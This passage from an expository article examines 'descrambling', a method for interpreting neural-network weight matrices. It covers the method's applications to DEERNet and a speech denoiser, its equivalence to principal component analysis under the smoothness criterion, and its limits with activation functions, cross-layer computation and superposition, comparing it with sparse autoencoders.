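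Keeley later compared the second matrix with the pseudo-inverse of the DEER kernel, which solves the integral equation in the least-squares sense, and found an approximate resemblance. His thesis still reports the distorted Chebyshev polynomials, but its closing list of what the network developed omits both them and frequency-division multiplexing. The filters, the frequency rescaling and the regularisation remain on the list.

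### Group embedding in the three-layer network

The preprint's supplement also covers a three-layer DEERNet. According to Amey and colleagues, its first and last matrices are similar to those of the two-layer network. They descrambled the middle matrix, fed it sine waves and compared the phases of the input and output waves. A wave's phase is the point in its cycle at which it starts. The matrix inverted the phase at some frequencies but not others. In its Fourier transform, the large entries lay on one diagonal for some frequencies and on the opposite diagonal for others.

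The proposed explanation is that DEERNet has to approximate an orthogonal matrix that is either a proper rotation, with determinant +1, or a reflection, with determinant −1, while its random starting weights may put it in the other set. Training moves in small steps, so it couldn't get from one set to the other, because no continuous path through orthogonal matrices connects them. The middle layer would solve this by placing both sets inside a larger, connected group that includes phase rotations, which the paper calls group embedding. The proposed test was to check the sign of the middle matrix's determinant, which turned out to be negative.

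This test can't support the claim, because the sign of the determinant depends on how the hidden neurons are numbered. For example, a middle matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) has determinant 5. If we swap the two neurons of the first hidden layer, the matrix's columns swap too, so its rows become (1, 2) and (3, 1) and its determinant becomes −5. The network still computes the same function, as long as we also swap the matching rows of the first matrix.

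Every three-layer DEERNet with a negative determinant has a counterpart with a positive one and identical outputs. Both numberings are equally likely under random starting weights, so a negative sign is exactly as likely as a positive one, whatever the middle layer does. Descrambling preserves the sign because the rotations it uses have determinant +1.

The phase inversions that prompted the explanation are also doubtful evidence. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency are equally smooth, so flipping the sign of one of them in the rotated signals doesn't change the smoothness criterion. But this flip moves the entries for that frequency from one diagonal of the Fourier transform to the other. The optimiser could therefore have produced either pattern from the same network with the same score. The published article lists the phases of frequency components among the "insignificant details"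 that differ between trained networks.

The premise has problems too. If the integral transform were an orthogonal matrix, its gains would all be exactly 1, so inverting it would not amplify noise and the DEER problem would not be ill-posed. The supplement claims only that the transform is orthogonal "in some Euclidean metric", which it doesn't specify. Training also doesn't keep the weights orthogonal. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) can turn into the identity if its last entry rises gradually from −1 through 0 to 1, and it isn't orthogonal in between. The two-layer DEERNet also learns the same task without a middle layer to act as a bridge.

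Keeley, who descrambled the middle matrix for the preprint, gives a different account in his thesis and doesn't mention group embedding. There he descrambled networks with three to five layers and found that the first and last layers did the same jobs as in the two-layer network. The Fourier transform made the middle matrices diagonal, as it does for a filter, so he inferred that these layers probably remove more noise. He also saw phase rotations, but later layers often reversed them, and he concluded that they had "no clear purpose".

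His denoising interpretation fits the better accuracy of deeper networks, though he offers it as a reasonable inference and not as a tested result.

### The speech denoiser

The preprint's other example is the network that removes noise from speech recordings. Amey and colleagues took it from the examples supplied with Matlab, a programming environment, and trained it without bias terms on recordings from the Common Voice database. They descrambled only the first layer, whose 1,032 inputs cover 129 frequencies at each of 8 moments.

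The raw weight matrix had no visible structure, but comparing each row with shifted copies of itself revealed a faint pattern that repeated every 129 entries, the length of one moment. The researchers then averaged the weights over the eight moments, which led them to choose the maximum diagonal norm as the descrambling criterion.

The result was only partly what the authors had hoped for. The rotation gathered about 50% of the matrix's Frobenius norm on the diagonal. This norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so if the 50% refers to the norm itself, the diagonal accounts for only a quarter of that sum. Much of the rest lay on other diagonals, which connect the output to the same frequencies at other moments. The authors interpret the main diagonal as a soft low-pass filter and the others as averaging or cancellation between moments, but leave the details to specialists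 in signal processing.

A strong main diagonal would not have been convincing evidence in any case, because the criterion asks for one. If all the gains of a square matrix are equal, some rotation makes it perfectly diagonal, whatever it does. Even a large square matrix of random numbers can have about 72% of its sum of squares on the diagonal after a suitable rotation. (The share is lower for a matrix with fewer rows than columns.)

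The other diagonals are better evidence because the criterion doesn't reward them and their spacing matches the repeating pattern in the raw matrix. They suggest that the layer treats a given frequency similarly at different times. But the researchers had already seen signs of this before they rotated anything.

### Later uses of the method

In their practical guide, Keeley and colleagues describe a redesigned DEERNet. It takes 512 points instead of 256, has six blocks of layers and replaces the tanh and log-sigmoid functions with softplus, a smooth curve that is nearly a straight line for large inputs. They don't report descrambling the new network, but they use the 2021 interpretation to explain its behaviour. For example, they attribute its tolerance of running echoes, a type of measurement artefact, to a digital filter in its input layer.

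The interpretation also influenced a design decision. Keeley and colleagues wanted a version of DEERNet for signals with many missing samples, but a network that received only the times and values of the remaining samples failed to learn. Based on what they had seen in DEERNet, they assumed that such networks develop efficient versions of known mathematics, which here would mean fitting a polynomial through the samples. That requires products of times and values, which this kind of network has difficulty computing. When they supplied these products as extra inputs, the accuracy came close to that for complete signals. The guess was useful, but its success doesn't establish that the network fits polynomials.

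Keeley's thesis applies descrambling only to versions of DEERNet and mentions acoustic filters only as a possible application. A search of arXiv preprints posted since June 2021 found one other paper on descrambling, the mathematical analysis by Sule and colleagues, and no application from 2025 or 2026. Other uses may have been published elsewhere, but the speech denoiser is the only practical network outside spectroscopy that the method's authors are known to have descrambled.

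## The view that descrambling is principal component analysis

Amey and colleagues found their descramblers by numerical search, which produces a descrambler for one network at a time but doesn't show what they all have in common. In *Emergence of the SVD as an Interpretable Factorization in Deep Learning*, Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023) studied what the search converges to under the smoothness criterion. Their revised version, *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, gives an exact formula that holds for any layer and any data set.

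### The score as a trace

For any matrix A, the sum of squares ‖A‖² equals Tr(AᵀA), where the trace Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change its trace, so

‖DPS‖² = Tr(SᵀPᵀDᵀDPS) = Tr(Pᵀ[DᵀD]P[SSᵀ])

The last expression is the Brockett function, named after Roger Brockett, who studied it in 1989 in work on matching problems. Descrambling is also a matching problem, between the eigenvectors of the two matrices in brackets.

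The eigenvectors of DᵀD are the waves, which are the columns of T. The eigenvalue ω of each wave is the penalty it pays for bending. The eigenvectors of SSᵀ/N are the principal components, which are the columns of U. The eigenvalue λ of each component is its mean square, or strength. If we number the waves from slowest to fastest and the components from strongest to weakest, the descrambler is

P = TUᵀ

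Uᵀ first splits a signal into its principal components, and T then builds a new signal with a wave in place of each component. The strongest component becomes the slowest wave, the next strongest becomes the next slowest, and so on.

### Why no other rotation scores lower

To compare P = TUᵀ with other rotations, define R = TᵀPU. The entry Rᵢⱼ is the amount of wave i in component j after P has rotated it. R is also a rotation, and the score becomes

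‖DPS‖²/N = Σᵢⱼ ωᵢ λⱼ Rᵢⱼ²

Each component's strength is divided among the waves, and each share is multiplied by the penalty of its wave. The shares are the squares Rᵢⱼ², which add up to 1 along every row and every column because the rows and columns of a rotation have length 1. All of a component's strength is therefore counted, and the components can't all be placed on the wave with the lowest penalty.

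By Birkhoff's theorem, any table of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns all add up to 1 is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which here represents a one-to-one pairing of components with waves. The score of any rotation is therefore a weighted average of the scores of such pairings, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. We only need to find the pairing with the lowest score.

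The rearrangement inequality identifies it. Suppose a component of strength 10 sits on a wave with penalty 4, while a component of strength 4 sits on the constant wave, which has no penalty. Together they cost 40. If they trade places, they cost 16. Whenever a stronger component has a higher penalty than a weaker one, a trade like this reduces the total, so the cheapest pairing puts the strongest component on the slowest wave and continues in order. This pairing is R = I, which means P = TUᵀ, and its score per input is

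λ₁ω₁ + λ₂ω₂ + ⋯ + λ_dω_d

(The revised paper squares the eigenvalues ω here by mistake, which doesn't affect the solution because squaring nonnegative numbers preserves their order.)

We can also swap the two components gradually by rotating them through an angle φ. Their contribution to the objective is then 40 − 24 sin²φ, which falls steadily to 28 at 45 degrees and 16 at 90 degrees. A wrong pairing is therefore never a local minimum where a search could get stuck, although the slope near it can be very gentle.

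### Four hidden neurons

Suppose a layer has four hidden neurons and its principal components have mean squares of 10, 4, 2 and 1. The simple second derivative from the earlier four-point example gives the four waves penalties of 0, 4, 4 and 16.

| Wave | Penalty | Strength in the best pairing | Cost | Strength in the worst pairing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
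| One-cycle cosine | 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| One-cycle sine | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Alternation | 16 | 1 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| Total | | | 40 | | 184 |

Every rotation of this layer scores between 40 and 184. (The cosine and sine have the same penalty, so exchanging their components costs nothing, and the minimum is not unique.)

Suppose also that the four neurons are uncorrelated, so that each neuron is a principal component. Then U is the identity and P = T. Before the rotation, the score is 102, because each neuron contributes 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times its mean square, and the mean squares add up to 17. Reordering the neurons leaves the score at 102, since a neuron contributes the same amount in every position, so the whole improvement from 102 to 40 comes from blending.

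For example, the preactivations (4, 2, 0, 0) score 56. The descrambler turns the 4 into a constant signal of 2 and the 2 into a one-cycle cosine. The result is about (3.41, 2, 0.59, 2), which scores 16. The method is meant to correct an arbitrary order of neurons, but here no order is smoother than any other.

### The rank of a component becomes a frequency

DEERNet's 80 hidden neurons allow for one constant wave, 39 cosine and sine pairs, and one alternation with 40 cycles. The formula assigns component 1 to the constant, components 2 and 3 to the waves with one cycle, components 4 and 5 to those with two cycles, and so on, up to component 80 for the alternation.

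This changes how we should read the Fourier transform of a descrambled matrix. On the hidden side, the transform multiplies by Tᵀ, which cancels the T in the descrambler:

TᵀPW = TᵀTUᵀW = UᵀW

So the plot shows the original weights in the coordinates of the principal components. Its hidden frequency axis ranks the components by strength, with two components at most frequencies. An entry at three cycles belongs to the sixth or seventh strongest component, whether or not anything in the layer oscillates three times.

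Because Sule and colleagues don't subtract the mean, the layer's average response influences the first component. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, descrambling turns the average response into a nearly constant signal, for which the penalty is almost zero.

The formula also confirms that descrambling removes the arbitrary order of the neurons. Suppose we reorder or rotate the hidden neurons by a matrix G. The weights become GW, the signals GS and the principal components GU. The new descrambler is TUᵀGᵀ, and GᵀG is the identity, so the descrambled matrix TUᵀGᵀGW equals TUᵀW, as before. If no two components are equally strong, the same wave basis gives the same descrambled matrix for every numbering of the neurons, apart from arbitrary signs.

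### What happens with more data

P depends on the inputs, so a different sample could give a different descrambler. Sule and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the descrambler converges as the sample grows. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the signals have finite mean squares, SSᵀ/N approaches its expected value by the law of large numbers. If the eigenvalues of that expected matrix are all different, the principal components also converge, apart from their signs. P then tends to TUᵀ, where U contains the principal components of the whole population of signals.

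The theorem assumes that the eigenvalues are different because equal eigenvalues leave the components undefined. If two hidden signals are uncorrelated and both have a mean square of 5, the mean square is 5 in every direction in the plane. One sample might give the matrix with rows (5.01, 0) and (0, 4.99), whose components lie along the axes. Another might give rows (5, 0.01) and (0.01, 5), whose components lie along the diagonals. The entries of the two matrices differ by only 0.01, but their components differ by 45 degrees.

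The 2023 version states a similar condition for the weight matrices, which must have distinct singular values. It argues that this is no practical restriction, since a tiny change to a matrix can separate equal values. But the example shows that with a finite sample, nearly equal values cause almost as much trouble as equal ones. An error in SSᵀ/N rotates a component by an angle that grows as the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalue shrinks. Strong, well-separated components therefore stabilise first as the sample grows, and weak components with nearly equal strengths may need far more data. The formula places these weak components on the fastest waves.

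### White data and noisy signals

A layer's signals depend on both its weights and its incoming data. The two effects are easy to separate when the incoming data are white, meaning that their autocorrelation matrix is the identity. Every direction then has the same mean square, and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.

For white data, SSᵀ/N tends to WWᵀ. With the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, this equals UΣ²Uᵀ, so the principal components of the signals are also the output patterns of the weight matrix. The descrambled matrix becomes

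PW = TUᵀUΣVᵀ = TΣVᵀ

Descrambling keeps the input patterns V and the gains Σ, and replaces the output patterns U with waves. For example, the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) from the earlier examples has gains of 10 and 5 and output patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying it by the two-point wave basis gives a matrix with rows of about (1.41, 7.78) and (7.07, 3.54). The gains and input patterns are unchanged, and the output patterns are now the two waves, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

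Sule and colleagues checked this on a trained fully connected network by feeding Gaussian random numbers to its first layer. After descrambling, the output patterns of the weight matrix were regular waves, as the theorem predicts.

Real inputs are not white, but adding white noise brings them closer to it. If an input is s + σξ, where s is the signal and ξ is zero-mean white noise independent of the signal, the autocorrelation matrix of the inputs is that of the signal plus σ²I. As σ grows, σ²I dominates, and the descrambled matrix approaches TΣVᵀ. According to the 2023 version, the distance between the descrambled matrix's output patterns and exact waves shrinks at least as fast as 1/σ².

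For example, suppose a layer has weight rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the input signal's autocorrelation matrix has 1 in all four places. The strongest output pattern of the weights is (1, 0). Without noise, the strongest principal component of the preactivations is (2, 1)/√5, about 27 degrees from that pattern. The angle falls to about 17 degrees if the noise has the same mean square as the signal in each input, 3.5 degrees with 10 times as much noise power, and 0.4 degrees with 100 times as much.

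In this limit, descrambling provides no information about the layer beyond what is in the SVD of its weights. But no network could recover distances from signals this noisy, so the limit is far from the conditions under which DEERNet is useful. For a real DEERNet, the exact formula P = TUᵀ still holds, but U also depends on the correlations in DEER signals.

The white-data result is harder to apply to deeper layers, because the activation function changes the statistics of the signals. Sule and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version that usually only the training data satisfy the assumption, which limits the theorem to the first layer. (Some networks deliberately whiten their hidden signals to make training easier, and these would be an exception.)

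In the 2023 version, they tried to avoid the problem by replacing the part of the network up to a given layer with its linear approximation near the average input. For DEERNet's second layer, the approximation and the full calculation gave similar-looking descrambled matrices, though Sule and colleagues describe them as "of limited interpretability". When they applied the approximate descrambler to one singular vector, the result lay between the fully descrambled vector and the original. This weakly supports the approximation. The exact formula doesn't need the approximation because it uses the signals as they are, nonlinear or not.

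### Information that the criterion ignores

The score depends on the signals only through SSᵀ, which contains their second moments, the averages of products of two neurons' signals. So does the gradient that Amey and colleagues derived for their search. We could therefore replace DEERNet's 100,000 training signals with 80 invented ones, each a suitably scaled principal component, and obtain the same descrambler.

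Two layers can therefore behave differently and still have the same descrambler. Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the preactivations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) for four inputs, and another layer produces (2√2, 0), (−2√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). In both layers, the neurons have mean squares of 4 and 1 and are uncorrelated, so SSᵀ is the same. But both neurons respond to every input in the first layer, while only one responds to each input in the second.

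That difference could be the most important fact about the layer for someone trying to understand it. The second layer might be sorting its inputs into two kinds, and the smoothness criterion does not show this.

Other criteria can distinguish the two layers. For example, the absolute values of the preactivations add up to 12 in the first layer and about 8.5 in the second. Amey and colleagues allow any criterion, including entropy, which can also depend on more than second moments. The equivalence with principal component analysis is a theorem about the smoothness criterion, not about every form of descrambling.

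It does cover the score for DEERNet's second layer, however, which includes the weights W₂ as well as the signals. If H contains the outputs of the first layer, the two terms combine into

‖DPH‖² + ‖DPW₂ᵀ‖² = Tr(Pᵀ[DᵀD]P[HHᵀ + W₂ᵀW₂])

This is another Brockett function, and the same proof applies. The descrambler still pairs eigenvectors with waves, but the eigenvectors now come from a mixture of the second moments of the signals and the weights.

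The SVD also gives an exact solution for the maximum diagonal sum for frequency data. For a square matrix W = UΣVᵀ, the rotation P = VUᵀ gives PW = VΣVᵀ, whose diagonal adds up to the sum of the gains. This rotation raised the diagonal sum from 9 to 15 in the earlier example. The maximum diagonal norm has no comparable formula in general.

### Replacing the search with an eigensolver

The formula gives a quicker way to descramble a layer. Once we have SSᵀ, a standard eigensolver finds U, and multiplying T by Uᵀ gives the descrambler. We don't have to choose a starting point or decide when a search has converged.

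Sule and colleagues compared this method with three searches on DEERNet's first layer. One started from the identity, another from the wave basis, and the third used a simplified form of the problem in which DᵀD is diagonal. The four methods gave different descramblers but nearly identical descrambled weights. In the Fourier transform, all four sets of weights had a notch at zero frequency and were concentrated at hidden frequencies of 10 or below.

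The eigensolver produced the sharpest cutoff. In the raw matrix, the part above frequency 10 had 79% of the norm of the whole matrix. The searches reduced this to between 5% and 8%, and the eigensolver reduced it to about 1%. Sule and colleagues therefore suggest that the direct method may be better for explaining networks.

In the exact solution, frequencies up to 10 contain the 21 strongest principal components, which explains the cutoff. The figure of 1% therefore means that nearly all of the weight matrix's norm belongs to those components. If the components have different strengths, every exact minimiser puts the same amount of the matrix at each frequency, because exact minimisers differ only in signs and in how they mix the sine and cosine of the same frequency. The larger figures from the searches therefore suggest that the searches stopped before reaching the minimum. Their scores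 could still be very close to the minimum, because putting a weak component on the wrong wave barely changes the score.

This comparison doesn't show that the original results were equally imprecise. Amey and colleagues used L-BFGS, while Sule and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a simpler method that often converges more slowly.

### Polynomials without descrambling

Sule and colleagues looked in the second layer's preactivations for the distorted Chebyshev polynomials of DEERNet's second weight matrix. These signals are already ordered by distance, so their principal components can be plotted directly, without using waves or any other method to arrange them.

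The strongest components resembled orthogonal polynomials. They alternated between odd functions, which change sign when reflected about the middle of the distance range, and even functions, which don't. They also oscillated out of phase with one another, which Sule and colleagues took as a sign that they were polynomials rather than sines and cosines.

To test the resemblance to Chebyshev polynomials, they shifted and rescaled the components and computed their inner products with the first 20 polynomials. An inner product multiplies two curves point by point and adds the results, so it is large when the curves match. If each component were one Chebyshev polynomial, and the polynomials were perpendicular, the table of inner products would be diagonal. The table was approximately banded, with its large entries near the diagonal, so each component seems to be a mixture of a few Chebyshev polynomials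 of neighbouring degrees.

This supports the view that the layer produces smooth, polynomial-like patterns, but it doesn't show that they are Chebyshev polynomials in particular, because Legendre polynomials would also give a band. For example, after scaling to unit length, the Legendre polynomial of degree 2 has inner products of 0.87, −0.49 and −0.12 with the Chebyshev polynomials of degrees 2, 4 and 6. Sule and colleagues claim only a resemblance to orthogonal polynomials, and call the Chebyshev interpretation a hypothesis.

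The polynomial patterns are nevertheless some of the best evidence for the original interpretation of DEERNet. They appear in the order the output already had, so the smoothness criterion can't have created them. Sule and colleagues also found them by a different calculation from the one Amey and colleagues used.

### Whether descrambling improves on the SVD

In the *PNAS* article, Amey and colleagues wrote that descrambler groups "improve on the principal component analysis", which for a weight matrix they equate with the SVD. Their claim is consistent with the theorem because they meant the SVD of the weights, while the theorem concerns the principal components of the signals. These coincide when the incoming data are white.

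When the data are not white, descrambling uses information that the SVD of the weights lacks. A weight matrix may have a large gain for an input pattern that never occurs in the data. The SVD of the weights ranks that pattern near the top, whereas the principal components of the signals rank directions by how strongly the layer responds to the data. Amey and colleagues are right about this, but ordinary principal component analysis of the signals has the same advantage.

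Singular vectors on a scrambled side are indeed hard to read, but we can read the layer without plotting them. For a first layer, each row of UᵀW contains the weights that produce one principal component, in time order, with the strongest component first. For a middle layer, we can use principal components on both sides. If U₁ contains the components of the signals entering the matrix and U₂ those of the signals leaving it, the entries of U₂ᵀWU₁ show how much each incoming component contributes to each outgoing one. The descrambled form of the same matrix is TU₂ᵀWU₁Tᵀ. (The two T's have different sizes if the layers have different widths.)

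Descrambling adds only the waves to principal component analysis. They can help an engineer, because a layer that acts on a sequence of principal components may be easier to recognise when it looks like a filter acting on a signal. But the smoothness criterion determines the waves before training, and they are the same for any layer with the same number of neurons.

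## The view that no rotation of a layer is enough

Sule and colleagues concede two drawbacks, concerning nonlinear interpretations and patterns across layers, and suggest new criteria and "less elegant group structures" as remedies. On the stronger view, neither remedy is enough, because a new criterion only selects a different member of the same group, and a larger group of matrices still only replaces a layer's signals with weighted sums of those signals.

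### Rotating before and after an activation function

An activation function acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the coordinates we use for the signal. Two tanh neurons with preactivations (2, 0) output (0.964, 0). If we first rotate the preactivations by 45 degrees, they become (1.414, 1.414), which tanh turns into (0.888, 0.888). Rotating back gives (1.256, 0). The first value is 30% larger than the original 0.964, and no tanh neuron could produce it, because tanh never exceeds 1.

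The error is much smaller for weak signals because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. For the signal (0.2, 0), the first output is 0.1974 without the rotation and 0.1987 with it, a difference of less than 1%.

ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has no such safe region. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) clockwise by 45 degrees, we get (0, −1.414), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back can't restore the lost signal. The same thing happens to inputs as small as (0.01, −0.01).

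### The rotations that commute

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of coordinates can pass through an activation function F. They looked for invertible matrices A that have a partner B such that

F(Az) = B F(z) for every signal z

A change of coordinates before the activation function then has an exact equivalent after it. Godfrey and colleagues prove that A can only reorder the neurons and rescale each one if F is neither constant nor linear and has a slope at all but finitely many points.

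The proof differentiates both sides with respect to one preactivation, zⱼ. Writing F′ for the slope of F, this gives

F′(Aᵢ₁z₁ + ⋯ + Aᵢₙzₙ) Aᵢⱼ = Bᵢⱼ F′(zⱼ)

Suppose Aᵢⱼ isn't zero, and hold zⱼ at a value where the slope isn't zero either. The right-hand side is now a constant. If row i of A had a second nonzero entry Aᵢₖ, we could vary zₖ and move the sum in brackets through every real number. The slope of F would then be the same everywhere, making F a straight line. So each row of A has exactly one nonzero entry. Because A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns.

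The rows of an orthogonal matrix have length 1, so its remaining entries must be 1 or −1. Whether −1 is possible depends on the activation function. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a sign flip passes through tanh. It doesn't pass through ReLU, because at z = −1 we have ReLU(−z) = 1 but ReLU(z) = 0, and no multiple of 0 equals 1. The orthogonal matrices that commute with ReLU are therefore the permutations, and those that commute with tanh are the signed permutations, which can also flip signs. (Softplus, which the redesigned DEERNet uses, allows only permutations.)

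These are very few of the available rotations. Two tanh neurons allow only turns by multiples of 90 degrees. In wider layers, the signed permutations are also isolated points among the rotations, and the smoothness criterion does not steer the search towards them.

Sule and colleagues say the descrambler would be a permutation in one case, when the layer is a convolution (the same filter applied at every position) and its inputs are white. The principal components are then the waves in a different order, so U = TΠ for some permutation Π, and the descrambler is TΠᵀTᵀ. They simplify this to Πᵀ, but Πᵀ is between T and Tᵀ, so T and Tᵀ don't cancel, and the product reorders the waves rather than the neurons.

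The earlier two-neuron notch filter, which passes only the alternating signal (1, −1), shows the difference. The descrambler makes this signal constant by flipping the sign of the second neuron. The simplified formula would swap the neurons instead, giving (−1, 1), which is as rough as the original. In wider layers, reordering the waves generally mixes neurons.

### Where the mixing goes

Amey and colleagues keep the network's output unchanged by inserting P⁻¹P. When P comes before the activation function F, the network next computes F(P⁻¹z) from the descrambled signal z, and this step mixes the coordinates that descrambling separated.

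Suppose P⁻¹ rotates by 45 degrees and F is tanh. The descrambled signal (2, 0) then becomes (0.888, 0.888), and (0, 2) becomes (−0.888, 0.888). If the two parts of the signal (2, 2) didn't affect each other, it would become the sum of these results, (0, 1.777), but it becomes (0, 0.993). In the original neuron coordinates, the parts don't affect each other, so tanh turns (2, 2) into exactly the sum of its outputs for (2, 0) and (0, 2).

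A descrambled first matrix can therefore correctly show which waves a layer produces without showing what happens to any of them next. Two waves that look like separate channels in the plot may interact as soon as they reach the activation function.

Placing P after the activation function avoids this problem. The rotated outputs go straight into Wₖ₊₁P⁻¹, a single matrix, so there is no nonlinear step between the readable signals and the readable weights. However, the rotation now separates these signals from the neurons that produced them.

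If there is no activation function between two matrices W₁ and W₂, any rotation P can be inserted between them without changing their product, because (W₂P⁻¹)(PW₁) equals W₂W₁. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such a layer has no privileged basis. Their examples include word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. An activation function creates a privileged basis because it singles out the directions of the neurons.

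Godfrey and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with two experiments. In one, they trained a five-layer image classifier and transformed the weights and biases of one layer without inserting the inverse. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 passes through the data. The later layers recovered much better from a random permutation with rescaling than from a random rotation. The next matrix can undo only the permutation with rescaling. Amey and colleagues always include the inverse, so this result isn't an objection to their procedure, but it does confirm that rotating the preactivations does more than relabel them.

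The other experiment is more relevant to readability. The researchers measured how many units in the image classifier ResNet-50 matched a concept from a fixed list, before and after random rotations. The further they rotated the signals away from the neurons, the fewer units matched. When they removed the ReLU from the layer's output and trained the network that way, rotation no longer reduced the number of matches, although far fewer units matched even before rotation. In ConvNeXt, which also lacks an activation function at this point, the number of matches increased with rotation.

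The comparison with random rotations is harsh on descrambling, which chooses its rotation carefully. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that only the order of the neurons needs fixing. If single neurons already have recognisable roles, mixing them to get a smooth signal can hide those roles.

### A computation that neither matrix contains

A layer's function may also depend on the activation function so heavily that its weights reveal little in any coordinates. Two ReLU neurons, for example, can compute the absolute value of a number x. One receives x, the other receives −x, and the output adds their activations:

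ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

The preactivations are (x, −x). The smoothness criterion turns them into (x, x) or (−x, −x), whose second derivative is zero. In this form, the first matrix appears to copy its input twice, perhaps with a change of sign, and nothing in it suggests an absolute value.

Descrambling the outputs of the activation function doesn't help either. Only one of the two neurons is active at a time, so the average product of their outputs is zero. If x and −x are equally common, the neurons also have equal mean squares, so every rotation of their outputs has the same smoothness score. The score doesn't depend on the switch from one neuron to the other, which is the entire computation here.

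Sule and colleagues suggest using a different criterion, which could help in this case. For instance, a criterion that rewards having few active signals would leave these two neurons as they are. Someone would still have to recognise that the layer acts as a switch, and that behaviour comes from ReLU, not from a weight matrix.

### Patterns across several layers

Descrambling chooses a separate rotation for each layer, so a computation spread across several layers is difficult to follow. Keeley's deeper versions of DEERNet may contain such a computation, because later layers often reversed the phase rotations of earlier ones. If two steps cancel each other, studying either matrix alone isn't enough, because the explanation has to cover both steps.

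Many modern networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The input and output must use the same coordinates for the sum to make sense. Godfrey and colleagues show that this ties the symmetries of connected layers together, so we can't transform each layer independently and keep the same architecture. Someone descrambling such a network would have to choose between one shared rotation, which might not suit any layer particularly well, and separate rotations with extra conversions at every addition.

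Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a small network whose computations extend over two layers. It has to return x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, 25 in each layer. The trained network used neurons from both layers for the same function, and each neuron took part in several functions. So a complete description of one layer would contain pieces of many functions without showing how they fit together.

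### Three features in two dimensions

That network also has to compute more functions than it has neurons. This raises a further objection, which applies even to a layer without an activation function. Rotating a layer of n neurons gives only n perpendicular directions, but a network may represent more than n things.

Interpretability researchers call a property of the input that a network represents a feature, and they usually model it as a direction in a layer's signal space. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features along the directions

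f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Each of the three features is at 120 degrees to the other two. The axes of a plane are at 90 degrees, so a rotation can put one of these features on an axis but never two. If we let P be any invertible matrix, we can send f₁ to (1, 0) and f₂ to (0, 1). But the three directions add up to zero, so f₃ must go to (−1, −1), which is on neither axis. No invertible matrix can put all three features on separate axes, because the plane has only two.

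The arrangement lets a network represent a third feature but causes errors when two features occur together, so it is useful if they rarely do. Suppose the next layer measures the signal along all three directions and then applies ReLU. When only the first feature is present, the signal is (1, 0) and the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are present together, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come through at half strength.

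Principal component analysis cannot find these directions. If one feature is present at a time and all three are equally common, the autocorrelation matrix of the signals has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The signals are then equally strong in all directions, so every rotation has the same smoothness score.

Suppose instead that the first feature is twice as common as each of the others. The strengths become 0.625 and 0.375, and the components are well defined. The first is f₁, and the second is (0, 1), the direction of f₂ − f₃. Someone who looked at the second component would see it respond positively to f₂ and negatively to f₃, and might look for a single property that explains both.

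Elhage and colleagues called this way of storing features superposition. The idea was older, and they related it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. They added a demonstration by training small ReLU networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then restore it. They varied the sparsity, which is the share of the time that a feature is absent.

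With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended strongly on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Three equally important and equally sparse features form the triangle in the example above.

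Wider layers have much more room for this. An n-dimensional space has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. However, Elhage and colleagues thought the regular shapes might be partly a peculiarity of their toy model, and considered it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who expect superposition look for more directions than a layer has neurons. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the signals of the first. It turns a layer's signal h into a longer list a of nonnegative numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the signal as a weighted sum of learned directions. A typical version minimises

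‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + ⋯ + aₘ)

where ĥ is the rebuilt signal and m is larger than the number of neurons. The second term penalises active latents, so each signal ends up with a description in terms of only a few directions.

In the three-feature example, an autoencoder with three latents can recover each feature separately, which no rotation can do. It measures the signal along f₁, f₂ and f₃ and applies ReLU, as the next layer did. Like descrambling, the method minimises a number as a stand-in for readability, and people must still recognise the result. But it optimises for sparsity instead of smoothness, and the latents' directions need not be perpendicular.

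The method has its own problems, several of which Braun and colleagues list. The rebuilt signal often differs noticeably from the original. A larger autoencoder tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, with no obvious point at which to stop. The method also doesn't explain some relationships between latents. In one language model, for example, the direction of a latent for Einstein was close to those of latents for physics, German topics and famous people.

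An autoencoder also describes the signals, and the weights still have to be worked out afterwards. Each latent may depend on many latents in the previous layer, in which case the connections could be as hard to read as the original matrix.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, object that circuits extracted this way only approximate the network. Such circuits show which features influenced which others for a particular input, but not what function connects them in general or how the network computes it. They instead examine the weights directly, as descrambling does. They trained small networks on logical formulas and looked at which weights were positive, negative or zero.

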